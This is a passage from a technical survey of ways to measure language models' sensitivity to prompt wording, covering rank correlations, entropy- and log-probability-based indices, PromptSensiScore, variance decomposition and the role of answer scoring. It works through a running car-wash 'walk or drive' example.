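R_i is the sum of model i's ranks across all wordings, and R̄ is the average of these sums. If two wordings rank three models in the same order, the sums are 2, 4 and 6, and W is 1. If the second wording reverses the order, each sum is 4 and W is 0. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten tasks from LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple language puzzles, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

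Kendall's τ measures how similarly two wordings rank a set of models. Without ties, it is the number of pairs of models that both wordings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In 15 of 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two paraphrases with a negative τ, which means that they put most pairs of models in opposite orders. Each task had around 200 paraphrases, which makes roughly 20,000 pairs of paraphrases, so the worst pair does not show how much two paraphrases typically disagree.

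Rank correlation can't be used on a single model. It also ignores the distance between scores, so two nearly tied models can swap places by chance and lower the correlation as much as a real reversal would. Sclar and colleagues therefore count a reversal only if it exceeds a minimum gap. When one of two Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, a different format reversed the result by at least two points about 14 percent of the time.

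### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, look at single inputs. Their setting is classification, in which a model sorts texts into a fixed set of C classes. They reword the instructions and average the model's probability for each class y over the rewordings, giving p(y | x) for input x. Sensitivity is the entropy of this average, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

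S(x) = −Σ_y p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln C

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. The sensitivity S(x) is 0 if every rewording leads to the same class, and 1 if the rewordings divide evenly among all the classes. The errands have two classes, "walk" and "drive". Sensitivity is 0 for the coffee and the car wash, 0.81 for the letter and the inspection, where one answer in four differs from the other three, and 1 for the tires. The average is 0.52, compared with the zero that accuracy gave.

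Computing sensitivity doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can measure it on real, unlabeled requests. For the same reason, the coffee and car wash questions get the same score, although the model is always right about one and always wrong about the other. The formula works best when each prompt has a single answer, and Errica and colleagues set the temperature to zero for their experiments. A model that gave "walk" and "drive" equal probabilities under every wording would have a sensitivity of 1, even though rewording made no difference.

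Their other measure, consistency, compares two inputs x and x′ that belong to the same class:

C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

Consistency is 1 if the rewordings produce the same mix of answers for both inputs, and 0 if the two mixes have nothing in common. Measuring it requires correct labels, which show which inputs should get the same answer. The inspection and the car wash both call for driving, but the model answers "drive" under three of four wordings for one and never for the other, so their consistency is only 0.25.

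Sensitivity and consistency together help show whether mistakes come from the prompt or the model. If both are high, the same rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout a class, and a better prompt may fix them. If consistency is low, the model may not distinguish the classes well. When Llama 3 sorted texts from the Web of Science, a database of research papers, into seven classes, consistency was 0.48 but sensitivity was only 0.04, so rewriting the prompt would probably have achieved little.

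### POSIX

A model's answer can stay the same while its confidence collapses. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure this with log-probabilities. They collect the model's response y_j to each of N prompts x_j with the same intent, then compute how likely the model would have been to give that response to each of the other prompts:

ψ = 1/[N(N − 1)] Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) |log P(y_j | x_i) − log P(y_j | x_j)|

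L_j is the length of response y_j in tokens, and dividing by it makes long and short responses comparable. POSIX, the index for a whole test, is the average of ψ over the test's questions.

Suppose the model gives "walk" a probability of 0.9 under wording A and 0.6 under wording B. It answers "walk" both times at temperature zero, so sensitivity as Errica and colleagues define it is 0, but ψ is 0.41, the logarithm of 0.9/0.6. If wording B instead gave "walk" a probability of 0.4, the answer would change to "drive" and ψ would rise to 1.30.

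POSIX can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and it also works for free text, which has no fixed set of classes. It can distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time, whereas accuracy is zero for both. But it requires the probability that the model assigns to any given response, which companies do not always provide. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of wordings. With 21 wordings per question, there are 420 comparisons per question, or almost six million for a test of 14,000 questions.

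POSIX has no upper limit, so it is hard to tell whether a value such as 0.4 is bad. It can also be high when the user gets the same advice from both wordings of a prompt, because it compares the probabilities of responses and not their meanings. This can happen if one wording makes "Take the car" likely and the other makes "You should drive" likely.

### PromptSensiScore

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, return to correctness but compare it question by question. For one question with a set P of prompts, they average the difference in score over all pairs of prompts:

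S = Σ_{i<j} |Y(p_i) − Y(p_j)| / [|P|(|P| − 1)/2]

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For open-ended requests, Y can be a grade between 0 and 1 from a judge, usually another language model. PromptSensiScore (PSS) is the average of S over all questions. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, PSS is the probability that, for a random question and two random wordings of it, the model gets the question right with one wording and wrong with the other.

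Four wordings make six pairs. Three of the six pairs disagree for the letter, three for the inspection, and four for the tires, so S is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.67 for these errands and 0 for the other two. The average over all five is a PSS of 0.33. Zhuo and colleagues consider a model robust when PSS is below 0.1. They designed the score for cases like this, in which a model seems stable overall but its answers to single questions change with the wording.

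The highest possible PSS is below 1 and depends on the number of wordings. A question that a model gets right under exactly half the wordings scores 0.67 with four wordings and 0.55 with the twelve that Zhuo and colleagues used, so the 0.1 threshold means slightly different things in studies that use different numbers of wordings. A model that gets every question wrong under every wording has a PSS of 0, the best possible score.

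### How much comes from the question, the wording and chance

None of these numbers shows whether wording matters much compared with everything else that makes a model right or wrong. Variance decomposition does. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it has the convenient property that one can split it into parts that add up. Romanou and colleagues write Y for the correctness of an answer, D for the question and P for the wording:

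Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The expression E_P[Y | D] is the average result for one question over all its wordings. The first term on the right measures how much these averages differ, or how much harder some questions are than others. The second measures how much the results for one question vary when only the wording changes.

For the five errands, 12 of 20 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The averages for the errands are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, and their variance is 0.115. The variances within the errands are 0, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0, which average 0.125. The variance between errands and the average variance within them add up to 0.24, and wording accounts for 0.125/0.24, or 52 percent. By this measure, wording affects whether an answer is right about as much as the choice of errand does.

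The decomposition also explains why the earlier measures disagree. The wording part is the sum of the variance of accuracy between wordings (σ²) and a remainder, which comes from wordings that help with some questions and hurt with others. In the example, σ² is 0, so the remainder is the whole 0.125. Spread and standard deviation depend only on differences in overall accuracy, while PSS also depends on the remainder. With right-or-wrong scores and n wordings for every question, PSS equals the wording part multiplied by 2n/(n − 1), which here is 0.125 × 8/3 = 0.33.

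Romanou and colleagues divide the variance due to wording by the total variance to get a brittleness score, which is about half for most of the open models they tested and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The score can be high even when few answers flip. If a model is always right on 92 questions out of 100 and right under three of four wordings on the other 8, wording accounts for 77 percent of the variance. If another model flips in the same way on 8 questions but is always right on 50 and always wrong on 42, the share is only 6 percent. Romanou and colleagues see this effect in MMLU and GPQA, two widely used tests on which many models have reached similar levels, so wording accounts for most of the remaining variation. The score also depends on which changes the researchers include, and theirs range from paraphrases to typos and rows of stray quotation marks.

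Chance makes a third part. If R stands for the run, meaning one of several attempts at the same prompt, the full formula is

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_{P,R}[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)].

The terms stand for the question, the wording and sampling. Estimating the sampling term takes several answers to each prompt, and Romanou and colleagues collected only one per prompt. Any randomness in the answers is therefore counted in the wording part, which is why they call that part an upper bound. Suppose the model had an even chance of saying "drive" about the tires under every wording. One answer per wording could easily produce the row in the table, and the two-part formula would attribute the chance variation to the wording.

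How much this matters depends on the model and the task. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examines whether models refuse harmful requests, with 20 answers to each prompt. It reports that for Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of the 20 in 92.5 percent of cases, and the majority of three answers did so in 95 percent. The 7.5 percent of cases in which a single answer differed from the majority could be at least as large as the effect a study of rewording is looking for.

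*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) cites a rule from Miller for deciding how many answers to sample per question. The number of answers, K, should be large enough that the average sampling variance divided by K is much smaller than the variance between questions. This is enough for estimating accuracy on a test. To isolate the effect of wording, one should instead compare the sampling variance with the variance between wordings, which may be much smaller and so require many more samples.

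### Purpose and articulation

A model that recommended walking for every errand would score very well on measures of how much answers change with rewording. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) addresses this problem by varying what the user wants as well as how the user phrases it. One of its questions asks how many 10-foot trucks to rent for a given number of moving boxes. The answer should change when the number of boxes changes, because that alters the question's purpose, but not when the question is rephrased, because that alters only its articulation.

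They translate each question through two other languages and back into English, have a model check that the request is still the same, and keep the 50 most varied versions out of 500. Each version comes with three different values, such as three numbers of boxes, and the model under test answers every prompt 50 times, which makes 7,500 answers per task. After reading off the number v in each answer and dividing it by its standard deviation, so that the total variance is 1, they compute three shares:

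- Purpose sensitivity: PS = Var_I(E[v | I])
- Articulation sensitivity: AS = E_I[Var_p(E[v | p] | I)]
- Model uncertainty: MU = E_I[E_p(Var(v | p) | I)]

I is the purpose, p is a prompt that expresses it, and PS + AS + MU = 1. The structure is the same as in the three-part formula above, except that the purpose replaces the question and v is the model's answer rather than whether it was right. The researchers also report PS/(PS + AS), which compares the change users want with the change they don't.

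The truck question shows why this is useful. Rephrasing had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's answers (an articulation share of about 0.4 percent), but the number of boxes had almost no effect either. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B clearly adjusted its answers to the number of boxes and was also somewhat more sensitive to phrasing. A measure of rewording alone would have favored the smaller model, whose answers were stable because they depended little on the question.

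The shares depend on which purposes the researchers choose, since 10, 100 and 1,000 boxes would produce more purpose sensitivity than 50, 55 and 60. They also don't measure correctness, so a model that always recommended ten times too many trucks could get an excellent result. Kunievsky and Evans accept this because they want to measure whether a model's answers track what the user is asking, and they consider factual accuracy a separate matter.

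### Evaluating with many prompts

If one wording can mislead, the obvious remedy is to test with many. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to combine the results depends on who wants to know. A company that builds a product around one fixed prompt can search for the best one, so it should look at the model's maximum score over the paraphrases, MaxP. It should then confirm that score on new questions, because the winning prompt may have won partly by luck. The developer of a general model should report the average, AvgP. For an application in which users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

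CPS = MaxP × [1 − (MaxP − AvgP)]

The part in brackets lowers the score of a model that does well only with the right prompt. In a task about rhyming words, the open model Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for the best maximum, 0.74, but its average was 0.17. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. The model with the five errands has a maximum and an average of 0.6, so its combined score is also 0.6, even though some of its answers flip.

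Testing every question with every paraphrase takes a lot of computation. To estimate the average for OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues instead gave each question one randomly chosen paraphrase and repeated the whole test 20 times. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which tests a small share of the combinations of prompts and questions and estimates the rest statistically. On several popular benchmarks, it recovered the distribution of scores over hundreds of prompts using only as many answers as it takes to test two to four prompts in full. With 200 prompts and 100 questions, that would be 200 to 400 answers instead of 20,000.

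PromptEval can also estimate quantiles, such as the score that a model exceeds with 95 percent of prompts. This usually describes performance with an unlucky choice of prompt better than the minimum does, because the minimum keeps falling as researchers find worse prompts.

### How many wordings are enough

The number of wordings needed to estimate average accuracy depends on σ, the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings. The uncertainty of an average over n randomly chosen wordings is about σ/√n, so reducing it to 1 point requires 25 wordings if σ is 5 points and 100 if σ is 10. No number of wordings is sure to capture the full spread between the best and worst prompts, because an untried prompt may always do worse.

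Researchers use anywhere from ten to a few hundred versions of each prompt. Errica and colleagues stopped at 30 after finding that more made little difference to their results. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, uses up to ten versions of each question, for a total of 2,131 prompts per model. It follows ReliableEval, a method by Lior and colleagues. According to *Don't Measure Once* (2026), ReliableEval uses the moments of the scores, such as their average and variance, to estimate how many runs a reliable result needs.

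These calculations assume that the wordings are a fair sample of what people would write, which is doubtful when one language model writes them all. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o did fairly little harm to most models' performance, and suspect that the paraphrases may make questions easier by standardizing the language. Adding more paraphrases from the same source would make the average more precise but would not make the wordings more representative. It also would not help if the problem were in how researchers mark the answers, a possibility that *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises.

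### When a change is an improvement

Suppose someone adds "Before you answer, consider what the goal requires" to wording A and enters the result in the table as a fifth wording. With this cue, the model gets all five errands right. The spread rises from 0 to 40 points, the standard deviation from 0 to 16 points, the share of questions that flip from 60 to 80 percent, and PSS from 0.33 to 0.36. All of these measures get worse even though the model gives its best advice with the new wording. If it had ignored the cue and kept advising the user to walk to the car wash, it would have been scored as stable.

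A cue is not a rewording, but the table includes one because the measures would otherwise contain no information about how the model responds to cues.

All the measures of sensitivity treat any change in the answer as a fault, except the framework of Kunievsky and Evans, which gives credit for changes that follow the user's purpose. But adding the cue changes only how the user asks. The user still wants the errand done sensibly, so the framework would count the improvement as articulation sensitivity, which a good model should not have. To find out whether a model was right to change its answer, researchers have to vary the facts as well as the wording.

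## How much of the measured sensitivity lies in the scoring

Most measures of sensitivity to rewording start from answers already marked right or wrong. If the marking depends on how an answer is phrased, a model can look unstable while giving the same advice every time. Suppose a chat model replies "drive" to one version of the car-wash question and "You should take the car" to another. A program that accepts only the word "drive" will mark the first answer right and the second wrong. Several of the best-known findings about rewording relied on roughly this kind of scoring, so it matters how much of the effect remains when the scoring is better.

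### The early findings

In the most quoted result, from 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts that contained one or more worked examples, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a base model, moved by as much as 76 points on a single task. But across their tasks and models, the median spread over ten formats was 7.5 points. GPT-3.5, a commercial chat model, had a maximum spread of 56 points and a median of 6.4, even with 320 formats.

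For these results, Sclar and colleagues counted the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. The spreads were even larger when they instead checked whether the generated text began with the expected answer, so the measured sensitivity depended on the scoring.

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap that is harder to blame on rigid scoring. The researchers wrote ten rewordings of each of a set of everyday requests with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. GPT-4 Turbo then estimated the chance that each model's answer was better than GPT-4 Turbo's own. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9 percent with the worst wordings and 55 percent with the best, a gap of about 45 points.

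Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst wording separately for each request and then averaged the scores, so a user would score 9 percent only by choosing the worst wording every time. The standard deviation across the eleven wordings was 15.6 points. Eleven random draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations, so one would expect a gap of roughly 45 points. Any randomness in the judge's verdicts would widen it. The worst wording was also hard to predict, since all three Llama models did worst with the same one in only about 2 percent of cases.

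### The same prompts scored in two ways

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, researchers tested the scoring directly. They ran seven chat models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each. Wherever a conventional scoring method existed, they scored the replies both with it and with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge saw the question and decided whether the model's reply matched the reference answer.

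Log-likelihood scoring, the conventional method for multiple-choice questions, compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options and treats the most likely one as its choice. Differences between the templates could easily make this scoring inaccurate. Some labeled the options with letters and others with numbers, and one asked for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows that instruction should give a high probability to "I" as its first word. The small probabilities left for A, B, C and D at that point may have little to do with the option it would go on to name.

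The difference was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Most of these questions have four options, so the lowest score was about what guessing would produce. With the judge, the model's accuracy averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Across the four open models, switching to the judge raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

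| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations in the first three rows cover the four open models, and those for MATH cover all seven models. The last column comes from human annotators, who checked one model per benchmark.

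A scoring program can be reliable. The one used for MATH, which simplifies mathematical expressions and recognizes equivalent ones, gave results as stable as the judge's. Switching to the judge also made a difference for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, cutting the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.018 and raising average accuracy from 37 to 56 percent. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent weakness came from the scoring, rather than from a real weakness that newer models fixed.

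The judge helped less with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation was 0.50 for the open models alone and 0.90 with the three commercial models included. The 0.50 is the fair figure to compare with log-likelihood scoring, which covered only the open models. Adding much stronger models makes any ranking look more stable, because every template puts them near the top.

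The judge can also add variation. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

Scoring can distort studies of cues in the same way. If a cue such as "think step by step" changes the form of an answer, a rigid scoring program may start or stop marking correct answers as correct, which changes the score even if the model reaches the same answers.

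### Stable averages, unstable answers

To check the judge, three students marked Gemma-2's or GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all twelve templates. Their marks agreed closely with the judge's, and the researchers took them as further proof that templates have minimal impact. Yet by the same marks, only 73 percent of the questions got the same verdict under every template. On GPQA-Diamond the share was 52 percent, so on 24 of the 50 questions Gemma-2 was marked right under some templates and wrong under others.

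Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy hardly moved, the verdict on 7 of the 50 questions changed at least once. Changes in opposite directions canceled out, as they did with the five errands in the previous section.

Still, one deviating template in twelve is enough to make a question count as unstable here, so PromptSensiScore, the rate at which two random templates disagree, is a better guide for a user. The researchers report agreement between templates as Fleiss' kappa (κ), a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. If p is the share of answers that are correct, the share of disagreeing pairs is

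disagreement = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p).

The factor 2p(1 − p) is at most 0.5, and κ is 0.67 for GPQA-Diamond, so two templates disagree on at most about 16 percent of its questions. Twelve templates make 66 pairs, and a single deviating template disagrees with the other eleven, so each unstable question has at least 11 disagreeing pairs. Since 48 percent of the questions are unstable, the average disagreement must be at least 8 percent. For all six benchmarks together, the same calculation gives between 4.5 and 9.3 percent. A user who rewords the instructions around a question will therefore usually get the same verdict, though noticeably less often when the question is hard.

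Some of these changes may still come from how the models worded their answers, since the students had instructions to mark ambiguous answers as wrong. Others probably come from guessing, which is a different problem from misreading a question the model could answer. All the models answered without random sampling, but when a model gives two options about equal probability, a small change in the prompt can change which one it picks.

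Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures how much an average hides. For each test example, Sadrieh takes the gap between the best and worst template and averages these gaps. This is the local span. The global span is the ordinary spread between templates over the whole test. The share of instability that the global figure misses is then

interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span.

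For the five errands, the fraction would be 100 percent, because all the wordings had the same accuracy. Across 11 test datasets and four models that Sadrieh had fine-tuned in various ways, it averaged 54 percent. The best template therefore usually depends on the example. But random changes would also produce a high fraction, so this result does not show that particular wordings systematically suit particular questions.

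Sadrieh's results also show that log-likelihood scoring can hide sensitivity. The thesis mainly uses Rouge-L, which compares the word sequence of a generated answer with that of the reference. When Sadrieh instead ranked the possible answers by probability, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank for all four models. Ranking restricts the choice to the possible answers, and the right one only has to be slightly more probable than the others, whatever the model would have written by itself. In *Flaw or Artifact?* the same kind of scoring exaggerated sensitivity, probably because the templates there changed the labels and the form of the reply.

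### Separators, paraphrases and diagnoses

The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* change the instructions and the layout but keep the question word for word, so the paper doesn't test the effect of rewording the question. This omission is important because people who ask a chat model for advice usually vary the question.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each answer about 600 science questions, first in the original wording and then as paraphrased by the other model. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. The scoring was strict because a program had to extract a single letter from an answer in a prescribed format. Navarro Carranza suspects that these format rules caused some of the errors. But the same rules applied to both versions, so they alone are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

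The paraphrases are a more serious problem. The automatic checks tested whether each one differed from the original and was long enough, but not whether it meant the same thing. Navarro Carranza found some that added or left out information. A model that was merely sensitive to wording should gain from a paraphrase about as often as it loses. The losses clearly outnumbered the gains, which suggests either that some paraphrases were worse questions or that the models had seen the originals in training.

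In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, such as a comma, a line break or a hash sign. Across 30 such characters, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate overall than the 8B model but no more stable.

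GPT-4o had the largest spread, from 79 percent with "@" to 33 percent with "?". Its average was 69 percent and its standard deviation 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Most separators evidently worked about equally well. Su and colleagues scored the models with the software behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and not with a judge that reads for meaning, which might well have found correct answers among GPT-4o's apparent failures. However, they also examined a model's attention during a task that involved looking up words in a list of examples, and found that good separators directed more of it to the relevant words. The separator can therefore affect how a model processes a prompt, but it is unclear how many of the lost points this explains.

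In medicine, it is easy to tell a badly formatted answer from a wrong one. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. Given the original prompt, the model diagnoses chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in the requested format. When some words are replaced with synonyms, it makes the same diagnosis but gets the format wrong. When the sentences are restructured, it wrongly diagnoses pulmonary edema. Only the wrong diagnosis would matter to a patient, but a strict scoring program could fail both answers.

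One case does not show how common such errors are, and the models Alkaeed tested, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are now old. Some of the rewordings are also questionable. For example, one replaces "auscultation", listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it.

### Why prompts with the same meaning come apart

Part of the explanation lies in how a model represents a prompt. As it processes the text, each layer of the network produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which later layers work out the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare the hidden states for two prompts that mean the same thing. They use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a point by a straight line. With h₀ as the hidden state for one prompt and Δh as the difference between the two states, the change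 in the log-probability of the correct next token y is approximately

Δ log π(y | h) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · Δh.

The gradient, ∇ log π, measures how steeply the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change cannot be larger than the product of the two lengths:

|Δ log π(y | h)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖.

In Llama3.2-3B, Liu and Chu found that the distance ‖Δh‖ between the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The limit on how much the prompts' probabilities could differ rose with it. If the model had moved the prompts closer together, somewhat as image classifiers group pictures of the same kind, they would have had to produce similar probabilities. When Liu and Chu forced the two states to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell.

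A high limit does not guarantee a large change, because the hidden state may move in a direction that hardly affects the token in question. The straight-line approximation also becomes less reliable as the distance grows. The comparison with image classifiers is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, which caps their distance at 2, but did not do this for the language models. Part of the growth could therefore come from longer vectors.

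Their other results fit the findings about scoring. Typos moved the hidden state more than stray punctuation or spacing did, probably because a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens. Paraphrases moved it least. In most of the models, the template also affected the next token's raw score more than the question did, which would make log-likelihood scoring fragile even when a model's full answers agree. But they tested only models of up to 4 billion parameters and studied single tokens, not complete answers.

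Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look at how words in a question work together. In "He is a green hand", an idiom for a beginner, "green" and "hand" have an effect in combination that neither has alone. To measure it, they hide words and record v, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer:

I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither).

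If these four values were 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the interaction would be 1.5. The same method works for larger groups of words, with more terms. Qin and colleagues calculate the interactions under two templates and keep the strong ones. For each, they divide the difference between its two values by the average size of those values. Their sensitivity score is the mean of these ratios and ranges from 0, for identical interactions, to 2.

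In one example, the model had to pick the animal that does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template left the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" almost unchanged, at 0.62 and 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which the model needs to answer correctly, fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the answer became wrong. Most of the strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

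Over 50 open models, scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. Fine-tuned models scored lower than their base versions in almost every case, and larger models lower than smaller ones in the same series. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, scored lower than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Adding worked examples also lowered scores, and for most models the first example had the largest effect. All four factors mainly stabilized interactions among a few words and did little for interactions among many. Interactions among many words may look unstable partly because of the formula, which needs 1,024 values for a group of ten words, so small shifts in those values can add up.

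The effect of scale is less settled than this suggests. Su and colleagues saw no benefit from it, and Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation rose from 13.3 points for the smallest Llama 2 chat model to 15.6 for the largest. The studies measure different things, and a larger model may combine words more consistently but still give answers of uneven quality.

### Reducing the effect

Some remedies need no training. Su and colleagues found that telling the model which separator the prompt uses raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14 points. This is a kind of cue, since it points out something already visible in the text. Cao and colleagues got more stable results by taking a vote among the answers to several wordings, which requires running the model several times.

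In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 11 versions of each of 12,000 instructions, and a judge scored every answer from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less across versions (R² = 0.70). Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because one bad answer both lowers the average and increases the spread. If ten versions score 90 and one scores 30, the average is 85 and the standard deviation is 17. Some versions also added irrelevant stories or were deliberately vague, so not all of the variation comes from rewording.

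Xie and colleagues then rewrote instructions to include technical terms and explicit steps. For programming tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell by 40 percent and the average rose from 77 to 83. For creative writing, the standard deviation halved but the average fell from 79 to 73. In one rewrite, a request for a function that sorts a list became a request for a particular sorting algorithm with set requirements. The answers vary less because the rewritten request allows fewer of them, and the user may not have wanted the added restrictions.

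Sadrieh tried to make the model itself more stable across phrasings. The usual approach is to fine-tune on many phrasings of each task, but different phrasings can push the model's parameters in different directions. In Llama3.2-1B, at least two phrasings pushed a given parameter in opposite directions in 57 percent of cases, and averaging the changes shrank the update by about a fifth. One of Sadrieh's methods, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest changes, finds the direction with the larger total change for each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction.

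On two small models, this method roughly halved the variation between templates on individual examples, including on kinds of task absent from the training data. It had no such advantage on two models with 8 billion parameters, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters to save computation. Shuffling all the phrasings together gave the best accuracy on three of the four models, but did not reliably make the answers to individual examples more stable.

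Sadrieh also looked at six examples on which the ordinary multi-phrasing version of Llama3.2-1B was especially inconsistent. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, though one of those four answers was wrong.

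## Whether a cue improves judgement or only shifts the answer

A cue seems most likely to have improved a model's reasoning when the answer changes from wrong to right. In February 2026, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six system prompts. With no system prompt, the model never recommended driving, the correct answer, and a line casting it as an expert adviser made no difference. When Jo added the STAR scheme (situation, task, action, result), it recommended driving 17 times out of 20.

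Supplying facts helped much less. When another system prompt stated that the user, Sarah, was at home and had a 2022 Honda Civic parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving only 6 times. This rose to 19 when the prompt combined the scheme with the facts, and to 20 when it also included background such as a recent road trip.

The wording of the answers fits Jo's explanation that the scheme works by making the model write down its goal. With the scheme alone, the line describing the task concerned the car in all 17 successes and the person in the three failures.

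The cue seems to have let the model use what it already had. But Jo asked only one question, and the right answer to it was always "drive".

### A model that always says "drive"

Li and colleagues object that a model can get a perfect score on such a test without considering the car, by recommending driving for every errand. They therefore remove the constraint and ask again. Someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card doesn't need the car there, so a model that understood the first question should change its answer to walking the 50 meters.

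The human results have the same gap. Wunderlich had the polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent chose "drive", a higher rate than 48 of the 53 models achieved. Nobody asked them about a gift card, so we don't know how many would have chosen "drive" for any errand.

To score pairs of questions, Li and colleagues define two probabilities:

p_A = P(cautious action | constraint present)

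p_R = P(cautious action | constraint removed)

The cautious action is the one the constraint calls for, in this case driving. Selectivity is the difference between the two:

S = p_A − p_R

It is 1 for a model that always drives to wash the car and always walks to buy the gift card, and 0 for any model that ignores the difference. There are two ways to fall short of 1. Over-activation, p_R, is acting on a constraint that does not apply. Under-activation, 1 − p_A, is missing a constraint that does, which is the original car-wash mistake. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on the two versions:

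balanced accuracy = ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2

Ordinary accuracy on questions like the original is just p_A. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it shows how far it overstates the paired result:

p_A − ½(1 + p_A − p_R) = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)] = ½(over-activation − under-activation)

Ordinary accuracy overstates a model's paired performance whenever the model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. On the main benchmark by Li and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 has a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, which gives a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Its ordinary accuracy exceeds its balanced accuracy by 0.09, half of its over-activation rate.

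If Jo's scheme also raised the rate of driving for a gift card from 0 to 85 percent, selectivity would stay at 0. Jo did not test this. The goals Claude wrote down make it unlikely, since a goal about buying a gift card would not mention moving the car.

### Moving the car wash farther away

Li and colleagues first tested seven open models with the log-probability score described earlier, which is positive when a model leans toward walking and negative when it leans toward driving. Six of the models leaned toward walking under all six phrasings of the car-wash question. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, leaned toward driving under all six.

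The researchers then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where the right answer does depend on distance. If a model treated the car's presence as decisive, Li and colleagues expected its car-wash score to stay flat and below zero at every distance. Instead, the score fell with distance for both errands. Depending on the model, the correlation between the two curves was 0.80 to 0.97, and the car-wash curve was lower by 2.0 to 10.1 on average.

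| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First distance favoring driving, coffee | First distance favoring driving, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
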